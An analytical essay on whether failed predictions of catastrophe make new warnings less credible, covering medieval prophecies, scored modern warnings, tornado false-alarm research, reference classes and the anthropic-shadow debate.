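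John of Rupescissa, a French Franciscan, had his great vision of Antichrist in July 1345, more than two years before the plague reached France. He was chained in a filthy prison, where a few months earlier he had a broken leg and maggots in the wound. When the plague came, he caught it, survived, and added it to the plan of history he had already worked out. He expected Antichrist to reign before 1370, followed by a thousand years of peace. His case fits the need account better than the evidence account, because his vision followed his own suffering and came before the public disaster.

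The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, but in most countries no large movement expected the end because of it. In the Eastern Cape, where the cattle killing had taken place, a Xhosa woman named Nontetha Nkwenkwe recovered from the illness and preached that God had sent it as a punishment and that judgement was near. Her instructions to give up alcohol and witchcraft were harmless, but the authorities put her in a mental hospital. As in 1856, a prophet offered an explanation after a disaster, but neither the epidemic nor the region determined what she asked people to do.

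These cases only partly support the prediction that expectations of the end rise with danger. Lungsickness explains much about where the Xhosa killed their cattle, and earthquakes made people more devout for a while. But fear usually came after the harm had begun, so it rarely served as a warning. It also depended on what people could see. The Aztecs could not have known about smallpox in 1491, however great the danger was. This pattern fits the vigilance account, in which people respond to signs of danger, and the need account, in which they respond to distress. Simeulue is the strongest case for the evidence account, because people there had learned from experience what a real danger looked like.

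### Which prophecies survive

Even this partial link may look stronger than it was, because people are more likely to preserve prophecies that seem to have come true. Suppose people write ten prophecies every decade, in good times and bad, and copyists preserve half of those from decades with a disaster but only a tenth of those from quiet decades. Historians will find five prophecies from each disaster decade and one from each quiet decade, and will wrongly conclude that disasters lead people to write five times as many.

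Writers also produced predictions of events that had already happened. John of Bassigny, a Frenchman, claimed to have learned the future from wise men in the Holy Land in 1341. His prophecy foretells a plague that lasts about 45 months, a French defeat around 1346, and the capture of the French king around 1356, all of which match real events. It then predicts the destruction of Paris before 1362, which did not happen. Lerner infers that John wrote around 1361, after the events he got right, because that is when his predictions start to go wrong. A reader who trusted the dates in the text would have thought that John had foreseen the Black Death.

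Some gaps in the record hide fear that did follow disaster. Short prophecies often circulated on single sheets, which people rarely kept, and most medieval peasants could not write down what they feared. Much of what we know about the Xhosa believers, many of whom starved, comes from the magistrates and missionaries who opposed them.

Lerner suggested comparing how many prophecies the Black Death and other disasters inspired, but thought this too difficult at the time. A useful comparison would also need to include quiet decades and date each text by the errors in its predictions. Bentzen's surveys avoid the problem because the interviewers asked their questions whether or not an earthquake had happened. Nobody seems to have used this method to ask about the end of the world.

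## How often have modern warnings of catastrophe been false?

Medieval prophecies are hard to check because their authors often hid or changed the dates. Modern scientists and officials usually publish warnings under their own names and say what they fear, so it should be easier to count how often they were wrong.

Weather forecasters count their false alarms. A tornado warning is a hit if a tornado touches down and a false alarm if none does, while a tornado that strikes without a warning is a miss. This works because a warning cannot stop a tornado from forming. But people who are warned that a chemical is harming them can stop making it, and then the disaster does not happen even though the warning was right. When a predicted disaster does not happen, the warning may have been false, or people may have averted the disaster. To tell which, we need to know what would have happened if everyone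 had ignored the warning.

| Warning | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Famine will kill hundreds of millions in the 1970s (1968) | Famines killed a few million | False alarm |
| An ice age is coming (some scientists and magazines, 1970s) | The world warmed | False alarm |
| Chlorofluorocarbons will damage the ozone layer (1974) | A hole opened, and governments banned the chemicals | Hit, then averted |
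| Computers will fail on 1 January 2000 | Scattered faults after a huge repair effort | Partly averted, partly false alarm |
| Smoking causes lung cancer (1950) | Smoking killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century | Hit |
| Lead in petrol will slowly poison the public (1925) | It did, for decades | Hit |
| None before 1981 | AIDS has killed more than 40 million people | Miss |
| The new influenza could be severe (2009) | It spread worldwide but was mild | Hit on spread, false alarm on severity |
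| A respiratory pandemic could kill tens of millions (2019) | Covid-19 | Hit |
| Nuclear bombs will go off within ten years (1960) | No country has used one in war since 1945 | False alarm |
| Asteroid 2024 YR4 has a 3 percent chance of hitting Earth (2025) | New measurements all but ruled it out | Depends on how we score a probability |

### Famine and global cooling

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich declared that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over" and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines in that decade, including one in Bangladesh in 1974, killed a few million people in all, and the world's population has more than doubled since the book was published.

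Some people argue that plant breeders averted the famines with new varieties of wheat and rice. India's wheat harvest roughly doubled between 1965 and 1972. The breeders' success counts against Ehrlich, because he had written that no crash programme could prevent the deaths. It would be a good defence if he had warned that people would starve unless farmers grew more food. His book did not prompt the breeders' work, because India was already importing the new seed in 1966.

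Scientists in the 1970s did not agree that the world was about to freeze, although people who doubt warnings of global warming often say they did. In *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008) searched journal archives for papers from 1965 to 1979 about how the climate might change over the following decades. They found 7 papers that pointed to cooling, 44 that pointed to warming and 20 that did neither. The cooling papers received only 12 percent of the citations.

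The fear of cooling had some basis. Average temperatures had been falling since the 1940s, mostly in the Northern Hemisphere. In 1971 the climate researchers Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated that four times as much dust and haze in the air could trigger an ice age. Critics soon found that the pair had overestimated the cooling and underestimated the warming from carbon dioxide. *Newsweek* ran a famous article called "The Cooling World" in 1975, but none of the four scientists it named offered a forecast.

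The figure of 44 overstates how many researchers were predicting warming. Peterson and colleagues counted a paper as "warming" even if it only calculated what would happen if carbon dioxide doubled, since scientists generally accepted that carbon dioxide was rising. Kirtley (2018) notes that worries about cooling were concentrated in the early years of the survey period, and five of the seven cooling papers appeared before 1975. But scientists came nowhere near a consensus on cooling in any year, and 24 leading climatologists questioned in 1977 tended to expect slight warming. A few scientists and several magazines raised a false alarm, and later writers attributed it to the whole profession.

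### Ozone and the year 2000

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. The warning was right about the cause but wrong about where and how fast the ozone would be lost. In 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals, and they later banned nearly all of them. The ozone layer is slowly recovering.

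We can be confident that the ban averted much worse ozone loss, because chemists had worked out the reactions that destroy ozone and measured them in the air over Antarctica. Paul Newman and his colleagues at NASA simulated a world without the ban and found that about two-thirds of the ozone would have been gone by 2065. The result comes from a model, but the same kind of model reproduces the observed losses.

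The year 2000 computer problem is harder to classify. Many programs stored the year as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. The fault was already causing failures by 1997, when a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its cash registers, which crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, and little went wrong on the day. However, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

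Sceptics of the Y2K repairs point out that Italy, Russia and South Korea prepared much less and also had few problems. This is good evidence that the worst predictions, of failing power grids and empty shops, were false. It is weaker evidence that the repairs as a whole were unnecessary, because those countries relied less on old custom-written programs and benefited from software that American companies had already fixed. The repairs probably prevented many billing errors and some dangerous faults, but not a collapse.

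### Warnings that people ignored

In 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported that lung cancer patients in London hospitals were much more likely to be heavy smokers than other patients. Cigarette sales in the United States nevertheless kept rising until 1981. In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

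The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* has a chapter on leaded petrol and calls such cases "false negatives", meaning that regulators failed to act. The warnings were right, so this count treats tobacco and lead as hits. A miss is a danger that nobody warned of, such as AIDS. The virus had been spreading among people for decades before doctors in the United States noticed the disease in 1981.

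### Influenza and Covid-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an influenza pandemic in June 2009. British officials planned for a worst case of 65,000 deaths, but fewer than 500 people with confirmed infections died. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and used about 6 million. Later estimates put first-year deaths worldwide at about 150,000 to 575,000, similar to an ordinary influenza season, though many more of the dead were young. Politicians at the Council of Europe accused the WHO of exaggerating.

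In September 2019, a panel set up by the WHO and the World Bank warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. Covid-19 appeared within months. The WHO estimates that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic.

Ridicule over the 2009 swine flu pandemic may have made the response to Covid-19 worse. France had stockpiled about a billion surgical masks by the end of 2009 but had only about 117 million at the start of 2020. Officials had other reasons for letting the stock shrink, including the masks' expiry dates and a decision that employers should keep their own. Still, a minister who has seen a predecessor face an inquiry over unused vaccine has little reason to ask for money to replace old masks.

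### Nuclear war and an asteroid

In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow told an American audience that some nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years at most. He was wrong, but the absence of nuclear war does not refute an estimate of 1 percent risk a year. At that rate, the chance of no nuclear war between the first Soviet bomb in 1949 and 2026 is about 46 percent.

Near misses are evidence that the risk was not zero. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more missiles and reported a malfunction. He was right, as sunlight on clouds had triggered the alarm. Although the alarm was false, it supports the warning that a nuclear war could start by accident. A list that recorded only "no war in 1983" would count the episode against that warning.

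The asteroid 2024 YR4 is an unusually clear case because astronomers state their uncertainty openly. A telescope in Chile discovered the roughly 60-metre asteroid in December 2024. NASA's estimate of the chance of it hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1 percent in late January, reached 3.1 percent on 18 February and fell below 0.01 percent within a week.

We should expect the estimated chance of an asteroid impact to rise and then collapse as astronomers measure the asteroid's orbit more accurately. Suppose they know only that it will cross a line 1.3 million kilometres long, with the Earth somewhere on it. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of a hit is about 1 percent. If better measurements shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3 percent. If another night's measurements then shorten the line so that the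 Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to almost nothing.

It would be unfair to call 2024 YR4 a failed prediction, since astronomers thought the asteroid would very probably miss Earth even when they put the chance of impact at about 3 percent. To test such estimates, we would have to collect many of them and check that about 3 in 100 of the asteroids rated at 3 percent do hit. The astronomers' response, extra time on large telescopes, also took so few resources that it would have been worthwhile even if the chance of impact had been far lower.

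### Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases

These cases are all famous, so they cannot show how often warnings are false. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, is the best-known attempt at a systematic count. It examines how often governments had regulated a danger that turned out not to exist, which critics of precautionary rules say happens all the time. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and listed 88 cases that somebody had described as an overreaction. Most came from four publications. They checked each case against reviews by international bodies such as the WHO or, where there were none, against national reviews and journal papers. They counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that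 the danger was not real.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
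| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were the 1976 American vaccination campaign against swine flu, officials' reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease was as severe as it had been the year before.

Hansen and Tickner's figures are less decisive than their conclusion that fear of false positives is misplaced. Of the 32 cases classed as either real risks or false positives, 4 (12.5 percent) were false. If every uncertain case also turned out to be false, the figure would be 36 of 64 (56 percent). Hansen and Tickner also left out alarms that led to no regulation, which is reasonable in a study of regulators but not in a count of warnings. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was a false alarm, and it led parents in Britain to leave their children unvaccinated.

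In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objects that Hansen and his colleagues, in the paper on which the chapter is based, counted many uncertain risks as real. For example, he says they accepted ambiguous statistical associations as causal and treated deliberately cautious upper estimates of a danger as its true size. At least one of their verdicts looks doubtful, since they class the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk although the US Food and Drug Administration regards it as generally safe. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but doubt that the number of genuine false positives would change much.

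Their sample contains only cases that someone had already called an overreaction. Such a sample should contain many false alarms, so finding so few supports their argument. But the sample leaves out every warning that nobody disputed, so we cannot use it to estimate what share of all warnings are false. Their claim that false positives are rare compared with false negatives has a similar weakness, because the European Environment Agency's editors chose the false negatives as examples of ignored warnings.

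Acting on a warning can be sensible even if the warning proves false. In January 1976 a new influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled that of 1918, and experts advised President Gerald Ford to vaccinate the whole country. He said, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution." The government vaccinated 40 million people, and the epidemic never came. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. Vaccinated people were at higher risk of the disease, and more than 4,100 lawsuits followed.

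The vaccination program was planned to cost $135 million, and the influenza pandemic of 1957 had cost the country about $7 billion and 70,000 lives. If vaccination could prevent half of such a loss, then by the smoke detector principle the money was well spent as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 4 percent, or about 6 percent at the final cost of roughly $220 million. This doesn't show that the government needed to inject everyone at once. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, which would have spared people the side effects, but others thought that distributing it would then take too long.

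### Warnings that came partly true

The blogger algon33 argues in a 2025 essay, *The Doomers Were Right*, that the warnings people now laugh at were often correct. In response to people who dismiss fears of new technology, including AI, algon33 lists old fears about coffee shops, textile machines, books and television. Coffee shops did become breeding grounds for revolution, machines did put textile workers out of work, and people who could read did stop memorising long poems. But algon33 adds that these warnings were "not wholly correct", since the changes did less damage than feared and brought benefits that algon33 thinks outweighed the losses.

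The essay is right that a warning has several parts. Someone may correctly foresee what an invention will do but misjudge how much harm will follow, or may object to a change that later generations welcome. A displaced weaver and his great-granddaughter, who wears cheap cotton shirts, would judge the same prediction differently. But the essay's evidence is thin. It chooses its examples with hindsight and asserts, without data, that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. Every important invention changes something, so a vague warning of change is almost always correct. None of the examples involves a catastrophe on the scale of a famine or a nuclear war, and the people who expected coffee to destroy society were wrong about the most important part of their warning.

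### What false alarms cost

A false alarm can waste money and, as in 1976, cause injuries. It may also lead people to ignore the next warning. Tornado warnings are a good test of this, because about three in four in the United States are false alarms.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. After they allowed for other differences, a tornado killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher. They did not observe whether people ignored the warnings, so something else about those places could explain part of the difference.

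Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 residents of affected counties within weeks of 17 weather events and asked what they had done. They estimated that where the share of false alarms was ten percentage points higher, the odds that people did anything to protect themselves were about 18 percent lower. People did not seem to know how common false alarms were. About 65 percent rated their frequency as 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, and these ratings did not predict what they did. Only 11 percent of the households in the sample took part, so the results may not hold for everyone.

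Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states. The actual share of false alarms in a person's county, which averaged almost 90 percent, did not predict whether that person had acted. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. After a false alarm, 58 percent said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning, and 44 percent said they would be more critical of it. These are intentions, and many people probably overestimate how well they would behave. Trainor and colleagues asked about a storm in the past few weeks, which people should remember better.

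An experiment can isolate the effect of false alarms from other differences between counties. In LeClerc and Joslyn's (2015) *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, people decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes wrong, and faced a large penalty if they did not salt and the roads froze. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, 354 people took part, and the researchers found a moderate cry-wolf effect. Making false alarms slightly rarer did not significantly change how often people followed the advice, while very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions. Telling people the probability of frost helped them more and made them more likely to follow the advice.

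The effect can be much stronger in a single town. The alarm system in Carnation, Washington, has gone off by mistake several times. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the mayor driving to the evacuation site each time and finding that "nobody's coming up".

Forecasters could reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but they would then miss more tornadoes. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, American forecasters have done this in recent years. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, showed how to include people's intolerance of false alarms when calculating a forecast's value. Suppose forecasters can warn of nine in ten tornadoes, with so many false alarms that only 60 percent of people take shelter, or of seven in ten, with few enough that 80 percent do. The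 first policy gets 54 percent of the people in danger into shelter and the second 56 percent, so they are almost equally good. Simmons and Sutter reached a similar conclusion from casualty figures.

Someone who warns of nuclear war or a pandemic faces the same choice with far less information. Tornado warnings come from one agency about one danger, and they come often enough for researchers to measure how people respond. People who grow tired of doomsday predictions may be treating a preacher, a biologist and a newspaper as a single source that keeps raising false alarms.

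### Why lists of failed predictions mislead

Websites and books list hundreds of failed predictions that the world would end. Because their compilers look for failures, they leave out warnings that came true, such as Henderson's about lead, which appears in histories of public health instead. Compilers also prefer predictions with a date and an absurd detail, which favours religious prophecies over a scientist's estimate of a 2 percent risk. They rarely ask whether anyone averted the disaster, so they usually list the year 2000 problem as a simple mistake.

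Some entries record predictions that few people made. In 2003 James Schlesinger, a former US energy secretary, quoted a 1972 report by the National Science Board as saying that the present warm period should be drawing to an end, "leading into the next glacial age". He left out the rest of the sentence, which put the glacial age about 20,000 years away. He also left out the following sentence, which said human activity had possibly or even probably changed the pattern already. Repetition can mislead experts too. Peterson told Science News that sceptics had repeated the story of global cooling so often that "we misremembered the tenor of the times."

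Companies have a reason to add to the lists of false alarms. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that firms recruited scientists and politicians to dismiss any danger linked to their products, real or not.

Collections of ignored warnings are just as biased in the other direction. After any disaster, historians can look for someone who predicted it, and if enough people make predictions, they will usually find one. They seldom mention what else that person predicted.

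A fair count would have to start from the warnings, not the outcomes. Researchers could take every warning of a disaster above a certain size in chosen journals, newspapers and government reports over a fixed period, as Peterson and colleagues did for climate papers. People who did not know the outcomes would record what each author feared, by when, how likely the author thought it was, and whether it depended on nobody acting. Other people would judge the outcomes. Before crediting action with averting a disaster, they would need separate evidence, such as a mechanism that scientists had measured or a comparison with countries that did nothing. They would score probabilities in groups, as for asteroids, and count each forecaster's repeated dates as one prediction. Finally, the researchers would list the large disasters of the period and check which ones nobody had warned of.

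Nobody seems to have calculated how often modern warnings have been false across all kinds of catastrophe. The work would be slow, and the hardest cases would still require judgement, because we cannot observe what would have happened in 2000, for example, if the old software had been left in place.

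## Do past failed predictions make the next warning less credible?

Most people know that predictions of the end keep failing, and many conclude that the next one will fail too. The best argument for this conclusion assumes only that people predict the end about as often in safe times as in dangerous ones, so it holds even if some past warnings were reasonable. If the assumption is right, we can learn almost nothing from a new prediction about whether we live in a dangerous time.

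Suppose humanity is in danger of destruction in one decade out of a hundred, and respected people always warn of it in that decade. If they also warn of doom in 90 percent of the safe decades, a warning raises the chance that the danger is real from 1 percent to about 1.1 percent. If they warn in only 10 percent of the safe decades, it raises the chance to about 9 percent.

In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor argues that Western countries have produced warnings of apocalypse almost continuously since the First World War. In the 1930s the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through attacks from the air. After 1945 people feared that fallout from nuclear bombs would poison the planet, and in the 1980s that soot from burning cities would block the sun and cause a "nuclear winter".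 Others expected overpopulation, exhausted mines, pollution or global warming to end civilisation, and many now expect AI to do it. Landau-Taylor says people give each apocalypse twenty or thirty years to arrive and then lose interest, usually without anyone admitting the mistake. He concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply."

Landau-Taylor's list contains fewer clear failures than it seems to. Baldwin was wrong about civilisation but right that bombers would destroy cities, and Landau-Taylor himself estimates that the war killed about 7 percent of Europeans. He also says that wealthy countries cleaned up their pollution by requiring new equipment in the 1970s, so people may have prevented the predicted harm. Nuclear winter is a claim about what would follow a large nuclear war, and no such war has happened. His better evidence against it is that smoke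 from Canadian wildfires in 2017 left the upper atmosphere much faster than the models predicted. That evidence would be just as strong if no earlier prediction had failed.

### Which past cases count?

To turn a record of failures into a probability, we can use the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. If something has happened s times in n cases, the rule puts the chance that it will happen in the next case at

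(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The rule assumes that the cases are alike and that we knew nothing about the rate beforehand. The past cases we use are called the reference class. The table applies the rule to three reference classes, all with invented numbers. Its last two columns show how the chance changes if we find evidence that is 20 or 1,000 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not.

| Reference class (invented numbers) | Came true | Chance for the next one | After evidence of 20 to 1 | After evidence of 1,000 to 1 |
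|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated prophecies | 0 of 100 | 1/102, or 1% | 17% | 91% |
| Warnings that explain how the harm would happen | 12 of 40 | 13/42, or 31% | 90% | 99.8% |
| Both together | 12 of 140 | 13/142, or 9% | 67% | 99% |

If we know nothing else about a new warning, our estimate of its chance of being right depends on which past warnings we group it with. The estimate is 1 percent if we group it with the prophecies and 31 percent if we group it with the warnings that explain a mechanism. The choice matters much less when we have strong evidence about the new warning itself.

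Many warnings fit more than one reference class. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, has a year in its title, like a dated prophecy, but it also describes step by step how AI might become dangerous. A sceptic can group it with Harold Camping's predictions, while a supporter can group it with chemists' warnings about the ozone layer. People who argue about AI online call this "reference class tennis", because each side answers the other's comparison with one of its own.

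We also have to decide what to count as one case. Leland Jensen and his deputy set twenty dates in fifteen years, all from the same beliefs. If our hundred failed prophecies came from only ten prophets, and we counted each prophet once, the rule would give 1/12, or about 8 percent, instead of 1 percent. The difference shows that the 1 percent came partly from treating repeated failures by the same people as independent evidence, though it is not a reason to take the next prophet more seriously.

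The result also depends on what counts as "came true." The twelve successes might include warnings about tobacco and leaded petrol, which were right about great harm but did not predict human extinction. If we count only extinctions, the record is 0 of 140, and the rule gives 1/142, or 0.7 percent. However, that count could never be above zero, because no one would survive human extinction to read the list.

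### Can survivors judge the risk of extinction?

Anyone who looks back at past predictions of human extinction will find that they all failed, however great the danger was, because a correct one would have left nobody to look back. This distortion is called an observation selection effect. It does not apply to famines, wars or the collapse of states, which leave survivors, so it cannot excuse Paul Ehrlich's predictions of mass starvation.

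Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that natural catastrophes look rarer than they are because only survivors can study the record. Their example is a volcanic eruption that has a 50 percent chance of happening in a million years and that humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving. Of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 would have the eruption, and people would survive it on 50. People would also be living on the 500 planets without an eruption, so 550 planets would be inhabited. Only 50 of those, or 9 percent, would have an eruption in their past, so the true chance of 50 percent is about 5.5 times what the survivors' records suggest.

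The gap grows as the catastrophe becomes deadlier. If an event always kills everyone, nobody can ever find one in their past. For such events, Ćirković and colleagues write, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They call the part of the past that nobody could be alive to observe the "anthropic shadow". For example, geologists could never find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit the Earth in the last million years, because they would not exist. The same reasoning applies to the largest volcanic eruptions, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares. Astronomers can get round the problem for asteroids by searching the sky for them directly.

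The philosopher Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The calculation uses a known eruption rate to predict what survivors would find, but survivors know what they have found and want to estimate the rate. Their survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, because survival is much more likely if they are.

Following the planets for longer shows how the two pieces of evidence combine. Suppose 100,000 dangerous planets each have a one-in-two chance of an eruption in every period, and 100,000 mild planets each have a one-in-eleven chance. On both kinds, life has a one-in-ten chance of surviving each eruption. After eleven periods, life remains on about 139 dangerous planets and 39,100 mild ones. Of these, about 54 dangerous planets and 3,860 mild ones have had exactly one eruption. Someone who finds one eruption in the past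 eleven periods is therefore about 72 times as likely to live on a mild planet as on a dangerous one, and on a mild planet the true chance of an eruption matches the one-in-eleven frequency in the record.

Counting planets in this way assumes we can treat ourselves as a random pick from the survivors, which some philosophers dispute. Thomas's main argument avoids that assumption. He imagines Jill, a Martian whose planet is never in danger, studying Earth's history. Because she could have found a dead planet, the shadow does not affect her, and she can estimate the rate of eruptions from the record in the ordinary way. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows everything she knows about its volcanoes. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which is no evidence about eruptions. So Jack should reach the same estimate.

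The online essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar point with Russian roulette. Suppose you pick one of two six-chamber revolvers at random, one with one bullet and the other with five, and fire it once at yourself. If you survive, the chance that you picked the safer gun is five in six, even though you could not have observed yourself dying.

The essay makes this claim for a single world. If there are so many worlds that some would survive even a very high risk, it is less clear what our own survival shows. Thomas also admits that his answer depends on a disputed view of how people should reason about their own existence. Still, the critics have the better case on the ordinary question of how dangerous our planet has been. They have shown that a person can learn from an outcome even if she could not have observed the alternative.

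If they are right, the failure of many extinction prophecies does provide some evidence that the risk on each date was low. If each of a hundred prophesied dates had carried a 10 percent chance of extinction, humanity would have had about a 1 in 38,000 chance of surviving them all. One failure is very weak evidence, because humanity would survive a 10 percent risk nine times out of ten.

### What 200,000 years of survival show

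The length of time humans have survived is a much better measure of natural dangers than prophecies, which are a poor one because prophets choose their dates for reasons that have nothing to do with volcanoes or asteroids. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses that survival time to estimate the highest yearly risk of extinction that fits our history, including the risk from hazards nobody has discovered.

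They assume a constant yearly risk μ, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), where e is about 2.718. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long is about 6 in 10 million, so they treat higher risks as almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000 the chance is 10 percent, so higher risks are unlikely but not absurd. Counting from an earlier date makes the limits stricter.

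| Where the count starts | Years survived | Yearly risk is probably below | Yearly risk is almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest widely accepted modern human fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human species | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

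These figures measure how poorly a high risk fits the fact that we survived. Thomas notes that someone who started with strong reasons to believe the risk was high could still believe it after taking our survival into account.

Snyder-Beattie's team also tested whether observation selection could have misled them. A species has to survive long enough to develop science before it can date its own fossils, so perhaps every species that does so finds a long past. They modelled the development of science as a chance event that could happen in any year. If extinction were common, the few species that reached science would have done so unusually fast and would find a short past. With a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1,000, for example, they would typically find only about 1,000 years behind them, whereas we find 200,000. In this model, however slowly science usually develops, selection raises the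 limits on yearly risk only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000, and from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 50,000.

The limits fail only if science always takes almost exactly as long to develop as it did for us. The team thinks this is implausible because human cultures have developed at very different speeds. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, while similar behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. Thomas thinks the test was unnecessary, because we know that science arose within 200,000 years and that fact doesn't change which risks fit our survival best. The two sides therefore end up with nearly the same limits.

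Evidence from other species is consistent with these limits. The highest estimate the team cites for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species each year, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance for any one species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide hit the Earth about once in six million years. By one estimate, very large volcanic eruptions happen every 17,000 years. If each one caused human extinction, the rate would be far above the limit of 1 in 87,000 and just below the limit of 1 in 14,000. But most of them do not seem to threaten humanity. The worst eruption of the past two million years came about 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa did well before and after it.

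Our history is a good reason to doubt anyone who says a natural disaster will probably kill us all soon. Even at a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance of extinction over fifty years is less than 0.06 percent. Someone who predicts that a comet will end humanity in our lifetime needs very strong evidence, such as a measured orbit.

The limits do not apply to dangers our ancestors never faced. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate this with the Cuban missile crisis, when President John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If a nuclear war had a one in a thousand chance of causing extinction, the risk of extinction in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest yearly risk they allow for natural hazards. Kennedy was guessing and the one in a thousand is an assumption, but surviving 200,000 years without nuclear weapons is not evidence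 that either figure is too high.

We can learn much less from the years since the first Soviet bomb, because there have been so few. Humanity would have had a 46 percent chance of surviving them if the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 100, and a 93 percent chance if it were 1 in 1,000. Survival was only about twice as likely at the lower risk, so it is weak evidence that the risk was that low.

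Past survival is even weaker evidence of safety when the danger is growing. The blogger Scott Alexander imagines someone who warns that 100 milligrams of a new drug might be unsafe. His friends take it and are fine, so he warns them about 250 milligrams and then about 500, and each time nothing happens. They decide he is a fraud, take 1,000 milligrams and die. Surviving the first three doses showed that those doses were safe, but the friends treated it as evidence that a larger dose was safe too. He had said only that each dose might be the harmful one, so his warnings were not failed predictions.

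### Arguing from a false fear about coffee

Alexander has also criticized a cruder version of the track-record argument that cites a single past fear that proved false. *The Doomers Were Right* mentions, for instance, that the AI scientist Yann LeCun compared fears of AI with old fears of coffee. Alexander says this is like arguing that AI must be a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

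Alexander considers two better readings of the argument. The coffee story might remind people that the public often panics about new things that turn out to be harmless. But people also ignore real dangers, such as tobacco and lead. To use past false alarms against a new warning, someone would have to show that false fears are more common than ignored dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has. Or the story might be one small piece of evidence among many. That would be fair if the speaker had picked a past fear at random, but he probably looked for a false one. He would have found one whether 5 percent or 95 percent of past fears were false, so his example cannot help us tell which is true.

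Alexander applies the same test to an argument from his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. Russell uses the story to warn against calling superintelligent AI impossible. Alexander had liked it but now admits that it has the same fault as the coffee argument, since one expert's mistake about what was possible is very little evidence about the next case.

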